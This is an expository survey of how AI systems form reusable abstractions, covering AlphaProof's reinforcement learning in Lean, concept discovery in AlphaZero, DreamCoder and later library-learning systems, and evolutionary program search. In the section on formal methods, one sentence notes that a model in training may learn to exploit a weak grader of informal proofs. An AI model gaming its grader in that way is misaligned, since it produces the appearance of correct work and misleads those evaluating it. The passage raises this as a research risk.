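DeepMind's AlphaProof learns without an expert program like Stockfish. It applies AlphaZero's approach to proofs in the Lean proof checker (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

The state in Lean consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that changes the state. For example, to prove that there is a prime larger than n, one can define p with a tactic as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The remaining goals are then to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n.

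AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. Given a proof state, it proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a value of −8 means that about eight tactics remain.

A tactic can be almost any text, so a short list of candidates may omit the one AlphaProof needs, as in DeepSeek's search. AlphaProof therefore asks the network for more tactics at states that the search keeps visiting. It does so when

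batches sampled so far ≤ C × N^α

where N is the number of visits and C and α are constants. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, for instance, a state with 100 visits would have had about ten batches. The program discards invalid tactics and merges those that lead to the same state. Visit counts therefore remain useful, even though the search works with text.

A proof can also split into several goals, all of which AlphaProof must prove. For example, it may have to show both that p is prime and that p is larger than n. If these goals need three and eight tactics, the pair gets a value of −8, the length of the longer branch, rather than −11, the total. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to divide a proof into parts of similar difficulty.

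When several parts all need proof, the search works on the hardest first, so that it spends little time on the easier ones if the hardest turns out to be impossible. It normally gives a state that needs m more tactics a score of γ^(m−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so that shorter proofs score higher. To choose between parts that all need proof, it uses 1 minus this score. With γ = 0.9, a goal that needs three tactics gets 0.19 and one that needs eight gets 0.52, so the search favours the second.

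### Training on 80 million statements

DeepMind first trained the network to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then trained the network on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had translated into Lean. A chess program can play millions of games from one starting position, but a proof system needs a new statement each time. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems. Later, the model repeatedly translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and a weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. Translations it proved equivalent became training examples.

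The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because it produced several versions of each problem and repeated the process as it improved. It translated 60 percent of 50 representative olympiad problems correctly on the first attempt. Mistranslations did less harm than one might expect, because AlphaProof can learn from a false statement by disproving it. For example, a statement may be false because the translation left out the condition that n is positive. For each attempt, a scheduling program chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove the statement.

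AlphaProof's scheduler favoured problems that the system solved only some of the time, and allowed more search after failures. The system trained only on successful proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero also learned from lost games. AlphaProof's policy learned to predict the tactics in those proofs and disproofs, and its value function learned to predict how many tactics remained.

This main stage used 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the translation used about 100,000 more. By the end, AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of a set of past olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. So the cycle of search and training that failed for DeepSeek in ordinary text worked in Lean.

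### More search and test-time training

AlphaProof can use extra computation on a hard problem by searching for longer or by training a copy of its network on that problem, which is a form of test-time training.

For the second method, Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean. Some are simpler or more general, some are possible lemmas, and others apply a similar idea elsewhere. For a problem about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. The copy then goes through the same reinforcement learning as before, but only on these variants and the original problem.

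The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two test sets, one of non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) and one of problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
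| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Longer search added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. The longest test-time training added another 14.6 and 16.7 points, but it used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search.

It is hard to tell from the table how much of the second gain came from learning, because Hubert and colleagues report no results for search alone beyond 12 hours. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 1.2 points on the IMO problems for each doubling of computation. If that rate had continued up to 500 TPU days, search alone would have reached about 56 percent, only two points below test-time training. On the Putnam problems it would have reached about 53 percent, about three points below. The gains from search might well have shrunk before then, and Hubert and colleagues say test-time training often solves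 problems that search alone can't.

With test-time training, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the number theory problems and 72.6 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20.3 percent of the problems in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements. Combinatorics problems often need a new way of looking at the situation, like the colouring in the domino puzzle, so a lack of new concepts may partly explain the low score. But the translator was also much weaker in combinatorics, which probably left AlphaProof with worse training problems.

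### The olympiad from 2024 to 2026

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO, a six-problem contest for top school students from around the world. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

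AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each solution. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and their first attempts to translate one of the combinatorics problems failed. For problems that required finding an unknown answer, Gemini generated 500 candidates each, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones. It disproved 99 percent of them on the first problem but only 7 percent on the hardest.

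A year later, language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language did better. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. Progress was so fast that the AlphaProof paper, which *Nature* published four months later, still described the IMO as out of reach for language models.

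In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect score for a model from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind RedNote. Huawei also announced a perfect score (HotNews.ro, *Premieră*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. The olympiad's organisers graded both companies' solutions, according to Jurnalul. An investor also claimed perfect scores for four other models, but agents based on Anthropic's Claude had graded their proofs, so those results are less certain.

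Formal proof is no longer the leading method at the olympiad. Writing in ordinary language avoids the translation step and lets a model work on geometry that Lean's library did not yet cover well. However, the systems that write in ordinary language are newer and benefited from one or two more years of progress, so their scores don't show which method would win with equal resources. The scores also don't show whether a company's system sampled many proofs and chose between them or wrote only one.

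Formal methods still have the advantage of certainty. An informal proof needs a competent grader, and a model in training may learn to exploit a weak one. Lean can check millions of proofs without this risk, provided the formal statement matches the intended one. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two 2025 systems listed by Hubert and colleagues, combine the two approaches by mixing explanations in ordinary language with Lean code. They solved 1.6 and 5.3 percent of the Putnam test problems, far fewer than AlphaProof did with two minutes of search, although how much computation they used is unknown.

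### Finding AlphaZero's chess concepts

A system can win games or prove theorems without forming new concepts while it works. Researchers examined AlphaZero's network to find out what it had learned.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that simple formulas could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's knowledge of openings.

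Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people might not know (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed and compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, given by a list of numbers v. For a position with activations z, v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for a v that scored the preferred line higher than the rejected ones at every step and used as few of the activations as possible.

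The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves. They trained this version on example positions and tested it on new ones, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

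In one example, White uses a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Provoking a pawn advance is a familiar idea, but Schut and colleagues consider the planned queen sacrifice potentially new.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts by solving a set of puzzles, studying AlphaZero's solutions, and trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0 to 42 percent for one player, and from 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44 percent for the others. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. In total, the players matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied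 unrelated positions, so the study gives encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn these concepts.

The evidence about AlphaZero itself is stronger. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the directions in its activations that represent some known strategic themes, the network found more of the right moves on puzzles about those themes. These concepts affect which moves AlphaZero proposes, as the third condition requires, but AlphaZero formed them during training rather than during a game.

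### Strong play with concepts missing

AlphaZero's method can also produce agents that play well overall but miss forced wins. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, trained small AlphaZero-style agents to play four-in-a-row, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid. The best eight agents averaged 90 Elo points above the best human player in the comparison. But the agents missed the win in 45 percent of 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force one within five moves. In some cases they blocked the opponent when they should have built threats of their own.

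The researchers could detect three in a row as a concept in the network, but not two in a row. A player with three in a row can often win on the next move, while two in a row matters for longer plans. Adding two in a row and other features from a model of human play to the agents' policy and value function improved accuracy on the puzzles by 13 percent.

This supports the idea that search works better with the right concepts. It doesn't show that DeepMind's much larger chess and Go programs have similar gaps. A concept that a simple test can't detect may also still be present in a more complicated form. The agents searched during every game without forming the missing features, and people then found and added them.

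### What AlphaProof keeps after test-time training

Test-time training comes closer to meeting the three conditions than AlphaZero's search does, because it changes the network's weights while AlphaProof is still working on the problem. It meets the third condition within that run, since the updated network proposes different tactics and assigns different values to states.

It may also meet the first condition. After proving many related statements, the network may have formed a new concept that helps with the original problem, or it may only have learned when to use tactics it already knew. Hubert and colleagues report which problems it solved, but that isn't enough to tell which of these happened. Within a single proof, a definition such as p in the prime example is a small new unit, but it is available only in the branch that contains it.

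The second condition holds only within a run. Several hard problems can share one run, so AlphaProof may learn something from one that helps with another. But each new run starts with a copy of the same general network. The copy may train for days on one olympiad problem, but Hubert and colleagues describe no step that adds what it learned to the original, so the proof is the only lasting result.

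Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems use "a known fixed library of mathematical concepts". Research mathematics requires people to extend that library, and AlphaProof was not designed to do this. AlphaProof trains on the proofs of the variants, but some of them could also be useful lemmas for later problems. Saving them would let AlphaProof keep some of what it learned without changing the general network.

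## Learning reusable programs, lemmas and written abstractions

AlphaProof loses what it learns during test-time training, but a system that writes down its discoveries as programs or lemmas can keep them easily, in a form people can read. Language models have made such systems much easier to build, but in the first careful counts, the models almost never used the same saved item twice.

### Chollet's case for program search

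François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills, not how many it already has. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* reports that he defines AGI the same way. On this view, a model that has memorised an enormous number of procedures could do well on familiar tests and still have little general intelligence.

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first is based on overall similarity, as when a person recognises a face, and neural networks are good at it. The second is based on exact structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions differ in only one operation and replaces both with a single function. Chollet thinks the second kind requires a search over discrete programs.

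He wants a neural network to guide this search with quick guesses about which parts might fit, much as AlphaZero's policy suggests moves. The system would build a program for each new task from a library of reusable parts and add any useful new part to it. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, founded a research company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

Their complaint is more about learning than network design. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that a transformer can formally represent very deep chains of deduction with perfect accuracy, but that the right learning algorithm is missing.

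### DreamCoder's cycle

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that has all the parts Chollet describes. The system, also called DreamCoder, learns to write programs from examples. One task might consist of several lists of numbers, each paired with its sorted version, and any program that correctly sorts every list is a solution. DreamCoder starts with a small programming language and repeats three phases.

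During the wake phase, a neural network uses a task's examples to estimate which functions the solution will use. DreamCoder then tests programs in order of their estimated probability and stores up to five solutions for each task.

*Abstraction.* The system looks for fragments that recur across its solutions. It names the most useful ones and adds them to the language as new functions.

The dreaming phase trains the network to propose programs in the enlarged language. A typical domain has only 100 to 200 training tasks, too few to train on alone, so DreamCoder creates more by generating random programs and running them to see what they do. Half of the training examples come from these "dreams" and half from real tasks the system has solved.

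DreamCoder treats the behaviour of each random program as a new problem, searches for the most probable program that behaves that way, and trains the network on what it finds rather than on the random program itself. Many programs do the same thing, and this teaches the network to look for one standard version.

The trained network thus offsets the extra choices that each new function adds to the search.

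### When a fragment is worth keeping

DreamCoder chooses new functions by how well they compress the solutions it has found. Take a fragment of six symbols that occurs five times. Written out in full, it costs 30 symbols. As a library entry, it costs six symbols for the definition and one for each of the five calls, or 11 altogether. If the fragment occurs only once, the entry costs seven symbols instead of six, so it isn't worth keeping. In general, naming a fragment of s symbols that occurs n times saves

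s × n − (s + n)

symbols. This leaves out one cost, which is that every new function makes the language larger. DreamCoder accounts for it by measuring length in terms of probability. Among libraries whose programs solve the tasks, it prefers the one with the lowest

cost = − log P(L) − Σ log P(ρ | L)

Here L is the library, and the sum is over the solutions ρ, each rewritten in its shortest form using L. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

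Suppose the language has ten equally likely symbols and the solutions contain 200 symbols in total. Each symbol takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the solutions take 664 bits. Naming a fragment that occurs five times reduces the total to 181 symbols. The language now has eleven symbols at 3.46 bits each, so the total falls to 626 bits and the new function is worth adding. If the fragment occurs only twice, naming it saves four symbols, but the total rises to 678 bits because each symbol takes more bits. Giving rarely used functions a low probability makes this increase per symbol smaller but never eliminates it. The rule thus limits the utility problem that slowed down Soar and PRODIGY.

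Two programs can share structure that isn't visible in their text. One program might double every number in a list and another subtract one from every number, each with its own loop. DreamCoder rewrites both into equivalent forms until a common part appears, in this case "map", a standard function that applies any operation to each element of a list. These two short programs have about 10¹⁴ possible rewrites. DreamCoder stores them all in a structure with a million nodes, which it can build in minutes.

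### What DreamCoder learned

In the list-processing domain, DreamCoder first learned a function that keeps only the elements that pass a test. It used this to write a function for the largest element, then used that one to write a function for the nth largest. It could then sort a list by using the nth-largest function to take the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written using only the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

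On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3 percent, while the best entrant, which had a handmade set of functions for each problem, solved 82.4 percent.

Both of DreamCoder's sleep phases contributed to this. On drawing and tower-building tasks, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while versions missing either phase and the other methods tested solved at most 60 percent. Versions that saved whole solutions without compressing them also did worse.

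Given numerical data from 60 physics laws and identities, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and basic list operations, built up vector algebra, and had learned 93 percent of the laws after eight cycles. One of its new functions was a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

DreamCoder therefore meets all three conditions in small domains. It forms new functions, keeps them in its library, and uses them to propose different programs. But it forms them between attempts and only from successes. In the domino puzzle, the idea of a "balanced" shape is useful because it explains a series of failures, and DreamCoder cannot compress a failure. The rule also favours ideas shared by several solved problems. A concept that would help solve a single very hard problem saves no symbols until the system has solved that problem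 without it.

### Why the method has been hard to scale

The cycle can't start unless the system can already solve some of the tasks in its original language. DreamCoder could initially solve 3.7 percent of the text-editing problems, which was enough, but a set of tasks with no easy problems would give it no solutions to compress. The researchers who choose the tasks therefore also design a kind of curriculum.

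Computation is a second obstacle. Learning a domain usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. In the most ambitious test, DreamCoder began with a few instructions from a 1959 version of Lisp and was given 20 exercises like those in an introductory programming course. It solved them all and reinvented much of the standard functional programming toolkit, but this took about five days on 64 processors. The number of ways to rewrite a program also grows exponentially with the number of evaluation steps a rewrite may span, so Ellis and colleagues allowed at most three steps.

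Later systems addressed these problems. Stitch searches the solutions top-down for good fragments, without listing every possible rewrite. LILO adds a language model that suggests programs alongside the ordinary search, then compresses and documents the results. Peano, which Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman introduced in 2022, applied a similar idea to school algebra exercises from Khan Academy. It worked from basic axioms and turned recurring sequences of steps in its solutions into proof tactics. Reinforcement learning alone got stuck on the harder exercises, but with the tactics Peano solved them all.

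A large language model makes much of this work unnecessary, because it has been trained on millions of programs and can already use functions such as "map". *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Li and Ellis that fine-tuning a language model and sampling from it many times does significantly better than LILO. Ellis led the work on DreamCoder, so this finding doesn't come from a critic of library learning. It suggests that a model can get most of the useful units from its training data in domains where people have already written many programs.

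### Symbolic search without a neural network

ARC-AGI is designed to rule out such prior knowledge with small grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. AlexNot (2026) attempts them without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that looks for the shortest accurate account of a puzzle's examples. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates and varies them. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting direct the search to likely rules.

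Case and Danger report that AlexNot solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, taking 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. NVARC won with about 24 percent, so the two systems probably solve partly different puzzles, though changes to NVARC's setup could also explain some of the gain.

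The combined result supports Chollet's view that search over programs adds something to a neural network. It provides much less evidence about learning new concepts, because the pattern-matchers contain the basic ideas that the search needs, and a program that fits one puzzle may not help with the next. Case and Danger only sketch a combination of AlexNot, DreamCoder and language models.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest, gave 2025 paper awards to two related methods. For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a small network from scratch on that puzzle alone to find a short description of it. It solved 20 to 34 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. SOAR (no relation to the 1980s architecture) has a language model write and revise programs, then trains the model on the record of that search. It reached 52 percent on ARC-AGI-1 without a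 handmade puzzle language. SOAR stores its discoveries in the model's weights, where they could help with later puzzles but are hard to identify.

### Training a model to write abstractions

A language model can also write an abstraction as a sentence or two of advice. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write such advice for a problem and a second model to solve the problem using the advice.

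One of the paper's examples, from AIME 2025, asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The first model suggests representing each divisor by its exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², every divisor has the form 3ᵃ × 5ᵇ, and the set must contain a divisor with a = 4 and one with b = 2 (possibly the same one). This makes it possible to count the suitable sets without checking each one. Of the 15 divisors, 12 have a below 4, 10 have b below 2, and 8 satisfy both conditions. The number of suitable sets is therefore 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 out of 32,768, which gives a probability of 109/128.

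Qu and colleagues first had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, summarise attempted solutions into pieces of advice. They kept the advice that helped another model solve the problem and discarded any that gave away the answer. The first model learned to imitate what was left. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it with

reward for advice z on problem x = average accuracy of the second model, given x and z

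The second model could learn to ignore the advice and solve the problem in its usual way. To prevent this, training also includes problems without advice, on which every answer receives zero reward. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so it can increase its reward only by using the advice.

Both models started from versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and the second model has 1.7 billion weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for RLAD and for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The rows with advice show averages over four pieces of advice for each problem.

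| Training | Prompt | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Problem only | 33.75 | 20.21 | 86.41 |
| None | With advice | 36.25 | 22.14 | 78.01 |
| DAPO | Problem only | 37.92 | 21.67 | 86.41 |
| DAPO | With advice | 34.90 | 21.88 | 81.99 |
| RLAD | Problem only | 38.04 | 23.54 | 87.25 |
| RLAD | With advice | 42.45 | 24.84 | 88.35 |

Advice often hurt models that hadn't learned to use it. After RLAD training, it helped on all three tests. On AIME 2025, RLAD with advice scored 4.5 points higher than DAPO without advice, a relative gain of about 12 percent. Qu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 44 percent on this test, which doesn't follow from the table. Even with the best of the four pieces of advice, which one can identify only after checking the answers, RLAD scores 48.33 percent, a relative gain of 27 percent.

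Two other results are more persuasive. The small model's advice also helped a strong solver, raising o4-mini's own accuracy on AIME 2025 from 80.4 to 85.8 percent. Another test compared 256 attempts per problem without advice to 256 attempts split evenly among 16 pieces of advice. At least one attempt was right on 65 percent of the problems without advice and on 71 percent with it. Solutions written with different advice were also less alike than repeated attempts without advice, which suggests that the advice broadened the search.

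RLAD meets the third condition, because the advice changes how the second model approaches the problem. It is unclear whether RLAD meets the first, because using exponents to describe divisors is a standard technique that the model probably recalled rather than invented. RLAD doesn't meet the second, because it writes advice for a single problem and has no library to store it in. Training makes the first model better at giving advice, but that is a general skill rather than a particular concept.

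### Keeping and recombining programs that score well

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, keeps its best programs and uses them to write new ones. A person writes an evaluator that runs a program and scores the result. FunSearch gives the language model a few of the highest-scoring programs so far, and the model writes a new version for the evaluator to score. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't take over the search.

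DeepMind applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous best of 496. The solution was a short program that built the set, so mathematicians could read it. In related work on the problem, the mathematicians, rather than FunSearch, recognised symmetries in the programs' results as a useful concept and used them to narrow the search, which then did even better.

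AlphaEvolve, the successor DeepMind announced in 2025, can change whole programs rather than a single function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen discovered in 1969.

The company Imbue used the same approach on ARC-AGI-2, and reports in *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) that evolving programs made cheap models two to three times as accurate. Its self-reported best scores were 34 percent with an open-weight model and 95 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it describes as comparable to the best closed models.

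Within a run, an evolutionary search can meet all three conditions. If a program with a new trick scores well, the search keeps the program and shows it to the model, which can reuse the trick in later programs. But the search keeps only complete programs for one problem. Unlike DreamCoder, FunSearch doesn't extract the trick, name it and make it available for other problems. It also needs an evaluator that can distinguish slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones, which is often impossible for proofs because a proof is either correct or not.

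### Whether language models reuse what they save

A system can build a large library and get better results without reusing anything in it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) looked for reuse in two systems reported to learn mathematical tools. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas for later proofs, and TroVE saves Python functions for word problems.

LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6 percent, appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE ended with 15 learned functions after 3,201 test questions. It reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes, a total of three times in correct solutions.

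On a set of 12 problems, a version of LEGO-Prover that couldn't share lemmas between problems solved only one fewer. TroVE without access to its library did better than the original in three of four subjects. Any benefit of these systems therefore seemed to come from making more attempts and correcting mistakes rather than from reuse.

LEGO-Prover might still use an old lemma as a model for a new one. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si measured this by how much of a lemma would have to change for it to appear in a proof. The system did adapt lemmas from its prompts, but it adapted the same lemma for several problems no more often than one would expect from similar lemmas it had never seen.

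They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has no library. One attempt by LEGO-Prover uses about six times as much computation as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove with GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with a different sample of problems for each model.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computation |
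|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, the library seems to help only when the simpler method gets less computation. Sesterhenn and colleagues found the same for TroVE. Its inventors had reported 20 percent accuracy on a set of competition problems, compared with 12 percent for a model with no library. Sesterhenn and colleagues gave the model with no library 15 attempts per problem, and it reached 24 percent. After they fixed an error in how TroVE chose between answers, it reached 25 percent, which was not significantly different statistically.

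This is strong evidence against these two systems but weaker evidence against the general idea. The models were small or are now old, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that the test problems may have offered little to reuse. Competition problems are varied, and standard Python libraries already cover most of what they share. Saving a function that tests for primes, for example, doesn't help a model that can already write one.

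Models may also have reusable units that don't appear in any library. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that a language model's internal state represents what a program computes separately from the programming language and the strategy. One example in the prompt is enough to set up this representation, and the model can then write the same computation in other languages. Counting saved functions would miss this reuse. However, the representation lasts only as long as the context, and the model may already have known the computation.

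### DreamProver's reply

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, respond directly to the critique, and Si is an author of both. Their system adapts DreamCoder's cycle to proofs in Lean. In the wake phase, it tries to prove 100 training theorems and breaks the hard ones into smaller statements. In the sleep phase, it groups similar statements, prompts a language model for a more general lemma that covers each group, and checks the lemma in Lean. When the lemma library is full, DreamProver deletes the least-used lemmas to keep the total below 100.

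The researchers counted how often these lemmas appeared in proofs of new theorems.

| Field | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

Among the lemmas that DreamProver used at least once, it used each an average of 2.7 times in inequalities, 1.3 times in number theory and 1.2 times in combinatorics. Even a single use shows that a lemma from the training problems transferred to a new theorem, but few lemmas in number theory and combinatorics were broadly useful.

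DreamProver solved 104 of 154 inequality problems with its library and 55 without it. With a larger collection of lemmas, made without grouping similar statements, it solved 53. With lemmas retrieved in the manner of LEGO-Prover, it solved 61. The quality and size of the library thus mattered more than having one. The paper also reports that DreamProver used about half as many tokens per test problem as Hilbert, a rival system that breaks proofs into parts. Building the library also takes computation, so it is worthwhile only if there are enough later problems in the same field.

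DreamProver clearly meets the second and third conditions. The first is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues say that the lemmas are typically well-known theorems, and the language model may have seen most of them in training. If so, DreamProver identifies which known results matter in a field and gives them to the model, which is valuable but is not the same as inventing a concept.

### Giving credit to useful abstractions

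DreamProver learns from a set of training theorems before testing. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoLib, which starts with an empty library and adds to it while working through the test problems. It stores skills (such as functions or solved subproblems) and insights (such as warnings about a common mistake), and merges similar entries.

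EvoLib makes several attempts at each problem, with different library entries in the prompt, and has the language model score them. A new skill z gets an immediate credit of

log (average score of the attempts that contain z / average score of all attempts)

When z is in the prompt for a later problem, it gets a further credit of

log (average score with z in the prompt / average score without z)

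A skill's weight is its highest immediate credit plus the average of its later credits, and EvoLib draws entries with higher weights more often. Suppose four attempts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and a new skill comes from the first. The four scores average 0.5, so the skill's immediate credit is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. If attempts at a later problem average 0.6 with the skill and 0.4 without it, its later credit is about 0.41 and its weight is about 1.0. If those two averages were swapped, the later credit would be about -0.41 and the weight about 0.18.

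This is a sort of value function for abstractions, an estimate of how good it is to know something. The estimate is noisy because it uses only a few attempts per problem. The model also produces the scores itself, using tests it wrote, a majority vote or its own judgement, so a mistake it makes consistently can score well. Xu and colleagues report that EvoLib beats earlier memory methods with the same amount of computation, and still does with noisier scores or a weaker judge.

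### Reuse in larger libraries

Agents that use saved skills are now common. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes public registries that support hundreds or thousands of them. Writing a good skill is still difficult. In a case study in the survey *SoK* (2026), skills that people selected and edited worked better than skills the agents wrote for themselves.

*SEAR* (2026) gives the most detailed recent counts of code reuse. In it, language models write programs for simulated robots and pass their code on to later tasks. In the first half of one set of tasks, Anthropic's Opus reused 202 different skills 660 times, far more than TroVE's three reuses. Other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Some of Opus's skills for gripping and steering carried over to another simulator, where 12 of them appeared in 52 percent of its programs.

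The models' final programs still used only 16 to 21 percent of the available skill modules, and a tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses. With Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the skill library lowered the success rate by 26 points over the first seven tasks but raised it by 24 to 35 points from the 28th task on, so a short experiment would have made the library look harmful.

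## Learning abstractions from an agent's own experience

DreamCoder and the systems that followed it store what they learn as programs, lemmas or advice, in languages that people designed. Richard Sutton and David Silver instead want an agent to form its concepts from what happens when it acts, and to keep doing so for as long as it runs. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind.

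In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton published a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". They predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from experience, which will eventually far outpace human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. These agents would learn world models and adapt to their surroundings over months or years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source.

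### Why learning would have to continue

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that, in the long run, methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning, beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. In a lecture covered by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he said that language models are both an example and a counterexample. They use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on what people have written.

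His main reason for continual learning is what he and Khurram Javed, another former student, call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed points out that two of the largest AI systems could not model each other. An agent therefore has to approximate, and because the best approximation depends on where the agent is, it would have to keep learning even if the world never changed. For example, a robot with enough memory for only one detailed map should keep a map of the building it is in and replace it when it moves to another.

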